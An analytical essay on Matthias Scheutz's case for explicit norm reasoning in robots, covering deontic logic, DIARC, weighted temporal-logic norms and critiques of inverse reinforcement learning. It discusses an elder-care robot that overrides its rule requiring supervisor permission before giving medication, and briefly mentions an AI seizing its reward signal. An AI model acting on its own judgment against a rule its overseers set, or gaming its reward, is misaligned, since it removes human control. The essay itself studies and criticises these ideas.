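# Matthias Scheutz's case for explicit ethical reasoning in autonomous agents

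## Why Scheutz holds that built-in precautions are not enough

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines behave ethically and whether they should reason about ethics themselves. Matthias Scheutz, who holds a chair in applied technology at Tufts University and runs its Human-Robot Interaction Lab, came to robot ethics in the mid-2000s and began programming robots to reason about norms in 2014. He thinks robots living among people should reason about ethics themselves. He believes they need an explicit representation of the rules people expect one another to follow, and need to use it when deciding what to do.

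### Norms and values

A norm is a shared expectation in a community about what one must, may or must not do in a given situation. In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) define it more strictly, as an instruction to perform or not perform an action in a given context, provided that enough people in the community follow the instruction and demand that others do too. This demand separates norms from habits. Many people put milk in their coffee without requiring others to do the same, but they do expect each other to queue for the coffee. Values such as fairness or dignity are broader than norms and apply to many kinds of action across many contexts.

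Roboticists usually call the problem of making machines behave acceptably "value alignment". In Tufts Now's *Building in Guardrails on Robots and AI* (2024), Scheutz argues for calling it "norm alignment" instead, because machines have no values and norms regulate social life more than they express anyone's individual assessment. For example, if he opened an umbrella and held it over his head during a meeting, he would break a social norm without offending anyone's values. For robots, he suggests starting with the law and a few large principles (don't kill, don't steal, be polite) and adapting them to local custom.

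The new name creates a problem, because nothing in the definition requires a norm to be good, and a community can follow and enforce an unjust one. In *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, Arnold and Scheutz (2023) acknowledge the complaint that norm-following robots could entrench outdated or oppressive practices. They reply briefly that efforts to change a practice often rely on norms too, and that much depends on which norms designers choose. This reply is fair but incomplete, because choosing between norms requires some standard beyond the norms themselves, which people ordinarily call "values".

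### Moor's four kinds of agent

Scheutz builds his case on a classification by James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College. Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), sorts machines as follows:

- An **ethical impact agent** has good or bad effects, whether or not anyone intended them. A digital watch qualifies if it gets its owner to appointments on time.
- An **implicit ethical agent** has safeguards in its design but no representation of the principles behind them. A cash machine pays out the right sum because its makers programmed it to, with no concept of honesty anywhere inside.
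- An **explicit ethical agent** represents ethical principles and uses them to work out what to do, including when they conflict. Moor's example is fictional: Isaac Asimov's robots, which consult three laws before acting.
- A **full ethical agent** also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, as a normal adult human does.

Moor thought research should aim for explicit ethical agents, since full agency is too ambitious a goal and implicit agency too modest. He left the method open, so a programmer might write the ethical knowledge down or a neural network might acquire it in training. Scheutz asks for explicit representations of norms, principles and values, and for reasoning that operates on them. A network trained to give sound verdicts could therefore meet Moor's criterion without meeting Scheutz's.

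### The open-world argument

The full argument appears in a book chapter. Scheutz, in *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures* (2016), reasons in roughly these steps:

1. Robots that make their own decisions among people act in an open world, where new things and events keep turning up.
2. Designers cannot imagine every use to which people will put a robot, or every setting, so they cannot build in a precaution for each.
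3. An implicit ethical agent will therefore meet situations that its precautions do not fit, and in some of them it will do harm.
4. Such a robot cannot register the harm it has done, so it cannot learn to avoid it.
5. A robot that represented norms and reasoned with them could detect more of these situations and do less harm in them.
6. A ban on autonomous robots is not realistic, so developers should build robots that reason in this way.

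Scheutz holds that letting robots learn on the job does not help, because it gives designers even less control over what the robots will do.

Two of Scheutz's cases, which he calls hypothetical but not unlikely, involve machines already in use. In the first, a cat jumps onto a stationary Roomba-type robot vacuum cleaner. The machine starts up fast, and the frightened cat leaps off awkwardly and sprains its ankle. In the second, a Kiva delivery robot in a warehouse senses a worker nearby and stops abruptly, as its obstacle avoidance requires, and the worker, who was about to dash past, runs into it. The warehouse case supports his argument more strongly because the precaution itself causes the injury.

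The cat example supports Scheutz's case less. To avoid hurting the cat, a robot would have to detect it and predict that a sudden start would frighten it into a bad jump. Without that prediction, a robot could have the norm "do not hurt animals" and still start up at full speed. The simple remedy is a slow start, which is one more built-in precaution. Scheutz could answer that someone will add the slow start only after the first injury, and that the next accident will involve something other than a cat.

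Scheutz's conclusion also becomes weaker over the course of the chapter. Early on, he claims that morally competent robots are the only way to minimise harm, short of a ban. By the end, he claims that explicit moral reasoning could mitigate the harm "or at least" reduce it. His premises support the second claim much better than the first. In *The Case for Explicit Ethical Agents*, an article in *AI Magazine*, Scheutz (2017) calls for moral and ethical competence in every cognitive system intended for human social settings. He observes that no existing cognitive architecture (an overall design for an agent's perception, memory and reasoning) has even the rudiments of it.

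### Repairing a decision rule

To show why adding more safeguards is not enough, Scheutz takes a faulty decision rule and tries to fix it. The rule has the form "in situation S, do action A", where A is morally impermissible in S.

The simplest precaution is a list of forbidden actions that the robot checks before it acts. If action A is on the list, the robot will not do it, but it may then do nothing, which can be as wrong as doing A. The designer can forbid inaction too, but then the robot has to take some other action B, which may also be wrong.

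Having the robot choose the best permitted action fails when no action is permitted. The permitted set in S contains all the actions that the robot's decision system treats as candidates there, minus the forbidden ones. If every candidate is forbidden, including inaction, the set is empty and the rule yields no action. The robot then stands still, which is itself forbidden.

When every action is impermissible, an obvious fallback is the one with the highest utility, the numerical score by which the robot ranks its options, but that action may not be the least wrong. It could even be the one that injures somebody most. Scheutz also cites the dictum that "rights trump utility", which he connects with the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. On that view, the robot should never treat killing a person as just another negative in the comparison.

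The last repair puts moral values into the score itself, which creates more problems. The robot may not know whom an action will hurt, or how badly. Finding out can be risky. Scheutz imagines a military transport vehicle with wounded people aboard that detours into enemy territory to judge whether it can rescue a stranded soldier. The calculation may also take longer than an emergency allows, and developers cannot work out answers in advance for situations nobody has thought of.

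Combining moral and non-moral costs can also let non-moral factors decide what a robot does. Suppose a robot finds a severely wounded person and can either carry the person straight to hospital or call for help and wait. Scheutz compares two assignments of costs that are morally identical and differ only in something else, such as the energy each action uses. He gives no figures, but invented ones show how this works. Suppose carrying has a moral value of 10 and waiting has a moral value of 6, and the robot subtracts the energy each action uses. If carrying uses 3 units and waiting uses none, carrying wins by 7 to 6. If carrying uses 5 units instead, waiting wins by 6 to 5, even though the wound is just as serious.

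This robot carries the person only while the moral advantage of carrying exceeds the extra energy it takes, so however large a finite moral value is, a high enough energy requirement will outweigh it. A designer could instead rank moral value strictly first and use energy only to break ties. That would save this patient, but the robot would also drain its battery for the smallest moral gain. Scheutz suspects that the right way to combine the two varies by situation, in which case no single formula will work.

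Even a workable moral score would leave moral dilemmas unresolved, because in a dilemma obeying one requirement means breaking another. Scheutz describes an elder-care robot that cannot reach the supervisor it must consult, and a self-driving car that can avoid a boy in the road only by hitting a parked car with someone inside. People disagree about such cases, and the numbers needed for a calculation will probably not be available in time. He thinks humans cope by reasoning with obligations, duties and norms, probably helped by empathy and by their ability to justify a broken rule afterwards. He wants robots to do at least some of this.

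### Does the conclusion follow?

The repairs do fail, mostly for the reasons Scheutz gives, but it is much less clear that their failure supports explicit reasoning. A list of forbidden actions is itself a crude explicit norm, so the first two failures count against simple rules at least as much as against safeguards. The chapter closes with questions that developers of explicit ethical agents must still answer, including how to detect a morally charged situation, choose among impermissible actions, bring moral values into utility and decide in time. These are the same difficulties that defeated the repairs. Scheutz acknowledges that nobody yet knows what human moral competence consists of, meaning the capacities people need to know norms, to judge and decide by them, and to talk about them. Eliminating the simple alternatives therefore leaves explicit reasoning as a candidate without showing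 that it would work.

Written norms also run into problems in an open world. Arnold and Scheutz point out that norms have unstated limits. A driver should stop at a red light, but should not wait for ever at a broken one or stay put when a police officer waves the traffic on. In Pittsburgh, a delivery robot followed a good norm by waiting for the light, but it stopped in a kerb cut, the ramp between pavement and road, and blocked a wheelchair user who was trying to cross. Arnold and Scheutz doubt that adding qualifications to such a rule would capture its "spirit", and they conclude that robots will need both common-sense inference and learning from data.

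Malle and colleagues also acknowledge the technical difficulties. In preliminary research they asked people which norms applied in everyday scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, and 95% of the norms people named were specific to one scene. A robot therefore has to recognise its context before it can select its norms. In 2019 they judged this to be out of reach wherever the context depended on relations between people, roles, actions and places. Checking every possible plan against every norm could also lead to a computational explosion. One of their remedies is to deploy the robot in a limited domain, such as a nursing home or a cafeteria. That is sensible engineering, but it avoids the open world that their argument started from. Connecting norms to actions is also difficult. Scheutz and Little, in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*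 (2025), still ask how an instruction like "do not steal" connects to behaviour.

Scheutz can still argue that a general norm should cover more situations than a built-in safeguard. A robot that can recognise an injured person could apply the norm "help an injured person" in situations that nobody listed in advance, whereas a sensor on a lift door works only for lift doors. How much more the norm would cover is an empirical question, and Scheutz's chapter offers no trial comparing robots that follow general norms with robots that rely on built-in safeguards.

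### Safe machines or moral machines

Other critics, van Wynsberghe and Robbins, reject the project altogether. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018), they quote Scheutz and argue against him that a machine can be safe without being a moral agent. Lawn mowers, blenders and lift doors can all hurt people, so engineers fit guards and sensors, or people restrict where the machines are used, as they normally do by keeping chainsaws out of nurseries. The critics say that if the aim is to prevent harm, the subject is safety, and the word "moral" misleads the public into thinking that the robot may care about them.

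Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also object to the scope of Scheutz's argument. He holds that any ordinary decision can become morally charged, because some choice might harm someone. They reply that if the potential for harm is enough to call for moral reasoning, industrial robots need it, and so does every connected television, fridge and kettle once harm includes the misuse of personal data. They distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role in it. A therapy dog in a care home needs training, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, is used in life-and-death situations, but a human operator makes the decisions. To deal with unpredictability, they propose restricting the setting in which a system operates. The designers of AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, may not know what move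 it will make next, but this is not a concern because it can only play Go.

In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan reply directly that the choice between safety and moral agency is a false dichotomy. They agree that a toaster only has to be safe, but a robot that merely avoids harming people will not pull anyone out of a river. A robotic triage nurse with too little medicine must weigh one patient's safety against another's. A carebot designed only for safety might insist that a patient take medicine they have chosen to refuse. Formosa and Ryan argue that the machine may need moral judgement in cases like these, if handing the decision to a human is impossible, too slow or otherwise unsuitable.

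This defeats a blanket rejection of moral machines. But Scheutz's vacuum cleaner and warehouse robot resemble none of these cases, since better sensing and gentler movement would have been enough to protect the cat and the worker. The wounded person and the military transport do resemble them. So the reply supports explicit reasoning in some robots with serious responsibilities, which is much less than Scheutz asked for in 2017.

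Arnold and Scheutz reply that a robot without norms is as vulnerable to error, deception and malice as a robot with them, and that norms apply in any shared space whether or not the robot represents them. The Pittsburgh case supports the second point. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could accept that point, however, and just ask for a better-designed delivery robot.

### Checking a robot before deployment

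Dennis and Slavkovik raise a more limited objection from within machine ethics. In *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong* (2018), they consider implicit ethical agents "clearly better" where such agents suffice, because developers can evaluate the agents' moral choices while building them and can give assurances about their conduct. They regard explicit agency as the only option where the context is unpredictable or too complex. They therefore disagree with Scheutz about how often his first premise holds. It largely does not hold for industrial robots, which have worked for decades in segregated spaces that only trained staff may enter.

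The claim about unpredictable contexts relies on Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*. They define an agent as explicitly ethical in a given choice if some theory of which actions are ethical partly predicts its behaviour, and does so better than any known rival, but nobody can guarantee that the agent will always pick one of those actions. Their example is a robotic floor cleaner in a house with a toddler and a staircase. If the maker can prove that the robot will never push the child down the stairs, the robot is implicitly ethical. If not, the maker can sell it for use under supervision or give it some ability to reason about the danger. A maker who gives it that ability can promise at most that the robot will always take certain considerations into account. Legally, an accident with the implicitly ethical robot points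 to a defective product, while an accident with the robot that reasons about danger raises something closer to a question of due care.

Much here depends on where one draws the line between implicit and explicit ethical agents. The roboticist Ronald Arkin designed an "ethical governor", a module that vetoes an autonomous weapon's use of force when it would break the laws of war. Dennis and Slavkovik discuss it among explicitly ethical systems, but Dyrkolbotn and colleagues, including Slavkovik, give a vehicle fitted with it as an example of an implicit agent. Scheutz calls an agent explicit because of what it represents, so an explicit agent in his sense could still come with guarantees.

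Researchers have verified some ethical reasoning systems, within limits. Dennis and Slavkovik describe ETHAN, a system that ranks emergency plans by how serious their ethical violations are. To check it, the developers replaced its planner with a component that generated random plans, each labelled with some combination of violations. They then used a model checker, a program that examines every possible execution of a system, to show that ETHAN chose a plan only if all the others carried a more serious violation. The proof takes the labels as given and does not show whether they are accurate. Researchers also checked a simplified model, on a five-by-five grid, of a robot that tries to intercept people heading into danger. The rescue probabilities they computed differed greatly from those they measured in experiments, in large part because the modelled environment differed from the real one.

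## How a robot reasons with explicit norms

In 2014, Scheutz and Malle's *Think and Do the Right Thing* worked through the elder-care case in formal logic and described their first changes to a robot's software to deal with such conflicts. The robot looks after a largely immobile patient at home. It must minimize the patient's pain, and it must get a remote supervisor's permission before giving any medication. One morning, the patient is in excruciating pain. The robot notices and offers help in finding a more comfortable position, but the patient asks for pain medication instead. The robot tries repeatedly to reach the supervisor and fails, perhaps because the wireless connection is down. It knows that the medication would be appropriate and harmless.

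### The conflict in deontic logic

Deontic logic is a formal logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. It adds the symbol O, "it is obligatory that", to the ordinary symbols ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and") and → ("if ... then"). Scheutz and Malle also use ◇ for "it is physically possible that". With "give" standing for "the robot gives the patient the medication", their derivation goes like this:

1. ¬permission → O¬give. Without permission, the robot must not give the medication.
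2. pain → O give. If the patient is in pain, the robot must give it.
3. ¬permission. The robot does not have permission.
4. pain. The patient is in pain.
5. O¬give. This follows from 1 and 3.
6. O give. This follows from 2 and 4.
7. ¬◇(give ∧ ¬give). The robot cannot both give the medication and not give it.

The robot has two obligations and can meet only one. Lines 5 and 6 state only what the robot ought to do, so the conflict does not become a logical contradiction until the robot also accepts that "ought implies can", a principle Scheutz and Malle trace to Kant and write as OA → ◇A. Lines 5 and 6 together give O(give ∧ ¬give). The principle then implies that giving and not giving are possible together, which contradicts line 7.

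In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) describe a further danger, "normative explosion". In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, and in standard deontic logic an agent that must do something must also do whatever follows from it. An obligation to give and not give the medication would therefore make everything obligatory, including throwing the patient's breakfast out of the window. Logicians can block the explosion only by weakening principles that look self-evident, such as "ought implies can".

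Scheutz and Malle acknowledge that writing norms down does not produce a decision. They imagine a robot that must not harm anyone and must follow a person's orders. The person then gives it an order it cannot carry out without hurting someone. If an obligation to act extends to everything the act necessarily brings about, the robot is both required and forbidden to do harm, and its explicit norms leave it with no action it can perform.

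### The way out through "ought implies can"

Scheutz and Malle suggest that the elder-care robot might use Kant's principle to resolve its dilemma. The robot has a duty to obtain permission, but it can't do so while the supervisor is out of reach, so the duty lapses. They then let the robot also drop rule 1, which bans giving medication without permission. The robot gives the medication and records its reasoning to show the supervisor later.

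Kant's principle does not justify dropping rule 1, because the robot can easily obey the ban by refraining. Someone who cannot reach a neighbour to ask to borrow a car may stop phoning, but still may not take the car. The principle cancels duties that nobody could carry out, whereas the robot could carry out either of the obligations in lines 5 and 6, though not both. At most, the principle shows that the two obligations cannot both hold, which is no reason to give up the ban instead of the duty to relieve pain.

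The robot needs a further premise. It might be that the ban exists only to make the robot consult someone, and so lapses when consultation is impossible. It might instead be that the supervisor would certainly have agreed, or that severe pain matters more than procedure. All three are plausible here because the medication is harmless, a fact that appears in the story but in none of the seven lines. A supervisor who introduced the rule because robots can be confident and wrong might reject all three.

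### What a morally competent robot would need

Logic of this kind covers only part of what Scheutz and his colleagues want. Malle and Scheutz (2014), in *Moral Competence in Social Robots*, divide moral competence into four components:

- a system of norms, with the concepts and language needed to communicate about them
- moral cognition and affect, which include noticing violations, assigning blame and responding with emotions such as empathy
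- moral decision-making and action
- moral communication, which includes explaining and justifying what one has done

The elder-care robot would use all four, because it has to know the rule about permission, recognise suffering, choose between its obligations and answer to the supervisor afterwards. Scheutz and Malle also want its planner to distinguish harm that an agent intends from harm that it merely foresees as a by-product of a legitimate act.

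Malle and colleagues later examined the first component more closely. They identified six properties of human norms and derived a requirement for artificial agents from each.

| Property | Among people | What the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Norms prescribe, prohibit or permit | Prescriptions that create goals, prohibitions that stop them and permissions that leave them in place |
| Context | Norms belong to particular settings | A way to recognise the setting and activate its norms |
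| Prevalence | Most people comply and know that others do | An estimate of compliance, which the designer starts off and the agent updates |
| Strength of demand | Demands range from "suggested" to "required" and from "frowned upon" to "forbidden" | A graded value, based on compliance, the force of people's demands and the severity of sanctions |
| Conflict | Breaking some norms is worse than breaking others | A method that uses strength of demand to minimise the cost of violations |
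| Structure | Norms probably form networks, with strong or widely shared ones at the core | Links between norms that tend to become active together |

Their preliminary data suggest that agreement drops quickly beyond the core norms. Among the eight norms people stated most often for everyday scenes, prevalence ranged from 94% for the first to 21% for the eighth. A designer who gave a robot eight norms for each room would include some that most people had not mentioned.

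Malle and colleagues propose a scale from 0 (prohibited) through 0.5 (optional) to 1 (prescribed), with a confidence interval to express prevalence. The scale captures degrees that the single symbol O cannot, but the agent still needs a way to decide which norm takes priority in the elder-care case. Giving the medication might score 0.05 under the rule about permission and 0.95 under the rule about pain. Averaging the two would give 0.5, or optional, and hide the conflict.

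### The action check in DIARC

Scheutz and Malle built their first attempt at such a decision into DIARC, the robot control architecture that Scheutz's group develops. In DIARC, a component called the Action Manager carries out scripts, which are sequences of actions that lead to a goal. They changed it to work as follows:

1. When a script starts, the Action Manager receives a set of impermissible actions, which can differ with the context.
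2. It checks whether each action in the script belongs to that set.
3. If one does, it looks for a permissible alternative, and may ask the task planner for a whole new plan.
4. If it finds none, it asks a moral reasoner, where the robot has one, whether to override the ban.
5. If the moral reasoner recommends an override, the robot performs the action, which stays on the list for next time. Otherwise the script fails.
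6. Throughout, the Action Manager records what it did, including where it generated alternatives and where the moral reasoner proposed overrides.

In the elder-care case, the script would have the robot fetch the medication and give it to the patient. Some other part of the system must already have determined that giving it is impermissible this morning. The Action Manager finds the action in the set of impermissible actions and looks for an alternative. Moving the patient into a better position is permissible, so if the planner counts that as relieving pain, the robot will do it without consulting the moral reasoner. If the planner does not, and another call to the supervisor fails, the Action Manager consults the moral reasoner. If the moral reasoner overrides the prohibition, the robot gives the patient the medication. Otherwise, the script fails and the patient remains in pain.

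The outcome therefore depends on the moral reasoner. Scheutz and Malle say that an override might be warranted if not performing the action would be morally worse than performing it, but they give no rule for comparing the two. Without one, the check is the list of forbidden actions that Scheutz himself found inadequate, plus a search for alternatives and a record. The record is useful because it would let a supervisor see exactly where the script stopped. But the check tests only what the robot is about to do, so a script that fails and leaves someone suffering doesn't trigger it. Scheutz and Malle call the work a first step and report no trials of it.

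### Banning states instead of actions

A second change lets designers ban states of the world. This is often more convenient, because a designer can ban patient dehydration without listing every action or omission that might lead to it. The Action Manager then has to check each goal in a script against the banned states.

A robot can easily check whether its goal is on a list of banned states, but a goal can also imply a banned state that it does not mention. Suppose the designer bans any state in which the patient has taken medicine without permission, and the robot's goal is for the patient to finish the drink by the bed. If someone has dissolved a tablet in the drink, reaching the goal brings about the banned state. The robot has to infer this from the goal and other things it knows.

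A robot that checks its goals against its norms has the most trouble with harmless goals. If a goal implies a banned state, a systematic search will eventually find a proof, but if it doesn't, the search may never end in a sufficiently expressive logic. Scheutz and Malle therefore want to limit the reasoning, but in 2014 they did not know how best to do so. Any limit also raises a moral question, because a robot that reaches it must either treat "no violation found so far" as permission or refuse some harmless goals.

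### Weighing one norm against another

Kasenberg and Scheutz later supplied the premise that the elder-care robot's moral reasoner lacked. Their starting principle is that when two obligations conflict, the agent may break the weaker one. To apply this principle, they give every norm a numerical weight and write the norm in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about sequences of states. They combine the norms with a Markov decision process, which models the states the world can be in, the actions available in each and the probabilities of their outcomes.

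At each time step, the robot chooses an action and decides whether to keep or suspend each norm. Suspending a norm adds a penalty equal to its weight. Later penalties count for less because they are multiplied by a discount factor for every step that passes. Kasenberg and Scheutz set this factor at 0.99. The robot looks for the course of action with the lowest expected total penalty.

They tested the method on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot with up to four norms: keep the rooms clean (weight 1), do not interrupt people who are talking (weight 5), avoid damage to itself (weight 200), and do not injure people or allow them to be injured (weight 40,000). When the robot meets a puddle that would damage it, it waits three steps for the water to evaporate, which carries a penalty of 2.97. When it meets broken glass and cannot warn anyone, it vacuums up the glass and accepts the damage, for a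 penalty of 200. Leaving the glass for one step would carry a penalty of at least 5,001, because a person has a one-in-eight chance of walking in.

In the last scenario the robot can warn the person, who may be on the phone. It interrupts the call and then leaves the glass on the floor for good, at a total cost of 103.96. Almost all of that comes from the room never being clean again, a cost that discounting limits to 100. With a discount factor of 0.996, the same choice would cost about 254, and the robot would vacuum up the glass instead. The robot's choice thus depends on the discount factor, and Kasenberg and Scheutz call it debatable whether future wrongs should count for less.

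The same arithmetic would settle the elder-care case once somebody provided the numbers. Suppose that giving medication without permission carries a one-time penalty of 50, and each step of untreated pain carries a penalty of 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total penalty for continuing pain passes 50 at the 69th step. The robot would give the medication at once if it expected the supervisor to be out of reach for at least that long, and would otherwise wait. If the penalty for breaking the ban were more than 100, the robot would never give the medication without permission, because the total penalty for even endless pain could not exceed 100.

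Weights are also open to Scheutz's objection that rights trump utility. With these weights, the robot would risk injuring a person to avoid damaging itself, as long as the one-off risk was below 1 in 200. *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions* (Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz, 2020) therefore adds priorities. The robot can't justify breaking a higher-priority norm by satisfying lower ones, however many, and weights matter only between norms of equal priority. That protects the most important norms, but it is too rigid for the elder-care robot. The robot would let the patient suffer indefinitely if the ban ranked higher, and would ignore the supervisor even to treat a mild headache if pain relief ranked higher.

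Somebody also has to choose the weights. In *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, Kasenberg and Scheutz present an algorithm that calculates them from observed behaviour when the norms are already known.

The four vacuum-cleaner scenarios show that the method can work on a small scale. Kasenberg and Scheutz chose the norms, weights and situations themselves, and judged the resulting behaviour "reasonable". The robot had a complete and correct model of its surroundings. The time and memory the method needs grow exponentially with the number of norms. Four norms give 16 combinations of "keep" and "suspend" for every physical action, and twenty would give more than a million. On a poster about the 2020 system, Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz still listed its planner as "impractical for nontrivial domains".

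### Justifying a decision in words

The elder-care robot was supposed to justify itself to the supervisor afterwards, and the group has built software that does this in a simple setting. In *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues imagine a robot shopping for someone who wants a pair of glasses and a watch. The robot can afford only one, and its rule against stealing outranks its rule to bring back everything, so it buys the glasses and leaves the watch.

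If the user asks why the robot did something, the software first checks whether the robot did it and then whether it could have avoided it. If both are true, the software works out the best course of action in which the robot does otherwise and compares the rules that each course would break. When the user asks why it did not leave with both the watch and the glasses, the robot replies that it could have, but that this would have broken more important rules. When questioned further, it explains that it would have bought the watch and taken the glasses without paying for them.

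Kasenberg and colleagues tested the wording on 89 people recruited online, each of whom read five written dialogues. One group read the full answers. A second group read vague answers, in which the robot claimed, for example, that the alternative would have broken more important rules, but gave no details. A third read answers that inserted the logical formulas almost word for word. People who read the full answers agreed more strongly than either other group that they understood what the robot was trying to communicate and how it made decisions. They also trusted its ability to obey norms more than readers of the literal formulas did (p = .004), but the difference from readers of the vague answers was not quite significant (p = .060).

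These ratings measure whether people felt they understood the robot, but nobody tested whether they could predict what it would do next. In their 2020 paper, Kasenberg and colleagues also caution that the study mainly compared ways of phrasing the answers and does not support the explanation algorithm itself. That algorithm works only where every action has a single certain outcome, which cannot be guaranteed for the robot in the care home.

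With software like this, the elder-care robot could tell its supervisor that withholding the medication would have broken a more important rule. If the supervisor asked why that rule is more important, the robot could only point to the ranking its designers gave it. The supervisor could at least change the rules. *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent whose users can add or remove norms in ordinary language and ask what would happen if the norms were different. A care home would have to decide who may do this, since a patient in pain has a motive to delete the rule about permission.

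### What an inspector can and cannot see

A supervisor reviewing the elder-care robot's records could read its norms, the facts it accepted, the alternatives it tried and the weights or priorities that determined its decision. This is an advantage over a machine whose safeguards contain no stated principle. But the supervisor could not tell from the records whether the patient was in pain. In line 4 of the derivation, "pain" is a label that a programmer attached to the output of a perception system, and every later step can be valid even if that output is wrong. In his chapter on moral competency, Scheutz expressly sets aside the question of how a robot would perceive that a situation is morally charged.

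Other researchers have left the same gap. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, surveyed working systems and found that their case studies either used very simple ways of gathering evidence or had an outside source supply it in the right form. One of the systems they describe monitors conversations between people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. People with the disease often lose control of their facial muscles, so caregivers miss cues they would normally pick up. A robot that reads pain from faces could likewise fail to record that these patients were in pain. The obligation to give medication would then never arise, and the robot's records would show that it had kept every norm.

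Dennis and Fisher list other difficulties that would remain even if philosophers agreed on the right ethical theory. A robot often has to weigh several ethical considerations in real time. It can search for another plan while someone is in pain, but not while someone is falling. It should also take the initiative, whereas DIARC's check begins only when a script already contains a forbidden action. Even readable rules can become hard to grasp as a whole. They describe a care robot with only six possible actions that needed a principle dividing its options into 13 regions, each with a different combination of ethical considerations.

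Dennis and Fisher propose separating the gathering of evidence from the ethical decision. Specialised components assess matters such as safety or privacy and pass their findings to an "ethical arbiter", which applies explicit rules. Engineers could then verify the arbiter without proving that the evidence is accurate. Dennis and Fisher acknowledge that the design solves none of the problems they list. Someone would still have to test the elder-care robot's pain detector on the patients the robot will look after.

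## Learning rewards or learning norms from behaviour

Programmers gave the elder-care robot its norms. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has suggested that machines could instead learn what people want by watching them. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a machine looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), it observes behaviour and infers the reward function, the scoring rule that the behaviour appears to maximise. In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), Russell imagines a domestic robot whose owner gets up, grinds something brown in a noisy machine, adds hot water and milk, and then seems happy. From this, the robot should learn that people value coffee in the morning.

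In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) say only that inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) "may offer a viable approach", but they explain why they considered it. Writing out human preferences by hand may be impractical for a machine that acts in many domains. Encoding the law literally was beyond the technology of the time, and it would have worked badly because law relies on people to interpret it case by case. With ordinary reinforcement learning, a very capable machine might seize control of its own reward signal.

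Another difficulty with IRL, which Andrew Ng and Russell described in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything, for example, makes any behaviour optimal. Their algorithms therefore favour rewards under which the observed behaviour clearly beats the alternatives.

### What behaviour leaves out

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, reply that people judge more than the visible action. If someone opens a fire hydrant, onlookers want to know the person's intention and reasons, such as putting out a fire. They also consider norms, perhaps a ban on using water in a drought, and counterfactuals, such as what else the person could have done. Behaviour can also mislead, because people who follow the same norm may act differently. When a patient is in pain, one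 carer may call a nurse while another rushes over to hold the patient's hand.

Inverse reinforcement learning can capture more than Arnold and colleagues allow. An inferred reward function attributes a goal to the demonstrator and, combined with a model of the world, predicts what the demonstrator would have done in other circumstances. Inverse reinforcement learning is much worse at capturing norms. A reward for queueing does not distinguish people who like queues from people whose neighbours would object if they pushed in. Under Malle and colleagues' definition, queueing is a norm because the neighbours demand it, and a learner may never see that demand if everyone complies.

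Arnold and colleagues also describe a shop where the demonstrations are bad. A trinket is worth 60 dollars to an agent and costs 30, so buying it is worth 30. A shoplifter who gets caught pays a penalty of 100. If a caught thief keeps the trinket, stealing is worth 60 − 100p, where p is the chance of capture. Ignoring a small penalty for time spent in the shop, stealing is worth more than buying when p is below 0.3. If the thief had to give the trinket back, the threshold would fall to about 0.19. An agent that maximises this reward will steal when detection is unlikely, and an IRL system that watches it will learn to steal too.

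Arnold and colleagues concede that any system that learns morality by observation can learn bad norms. A system that inferred norms from shoplifters would learn a shoplifter's norms. Their remaining objection to inverse reinforcement learning is that it is opaque, so people would find it hard to correct the robot by talking to it.

### A norm that depends on the past

Their technical objection concerns memory. Standard IRL assumes that rewards are Markov, meaning they depend only on the latest step. For any such reward, some fixed rule that assigns one action to each state does as well as any other behaviour, so the agent never needs to remember earlier steps.

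Arnold and colleagues give an example with three states, arranged like places in a row. From either end, the robot can only move to the middle. From the middle, it can go left or right. The two norms in effect require it to go right after arriving from the left, and left after arriving from the right. A robot that obeys them walks back and forth along the row, which requires it to remember where it came from.

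They write that any fixed rule will break the norms "50 percent of the time", but the true figure is higher. A robot that starts on the left and always chooses right obeys the norms on its first pass. It then moves back and forth between the middle and the right, breaking a norm on every later pass. A robot that always chooses left breaks a norm on every pass.

Choosing at random helps a little. If the robot goes right with probability x, then in the long run it arrives from the right on a fraction x of its passes and from the left on the remaining 1 − x. It acts correctly when it arrives from one side and goes to the other, which happens with probability (1 − x)x + x(1 − x) = 2x(1 − x). This is never more than one half, so a robot without memory can do no better than fifty percent, and the correction strengthens the argument.

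### The consent experiment

Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, tested IRL on a more realistic norm, that a robot should care for a patient if and only if the patient's latest signal was consent. At each time step the patient gives consent with probability 0.1, withdraws it with probability 0.1, and otherwise sends no signal. The state records the patient's current signal, if any, and whether the robot gave care in the previous step.

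Kasenberg and colleagues write the norm in LTL, in which G means "always", F "eventually", X "at the next step" and U "until":

G((consentGiven → ((X careGiven) U consentWithdrawn)) ∧ (consentWithdrawn → ((¬X careGiven) U consentGiven)))

In words, once the patient consents, the robot must give care at each following step until the patient withdraws consent, and it must then give none until the patient consents again. The formula is slightly stricter than the norm. In LTL, "A until B" also requires B to happen eventually, so the robot would be in breach if a patient consented and never changed their mind. This causes no problem in the simulation, where signals keep coming, but it shows how easily a formula can differ from the rule its writer intended.

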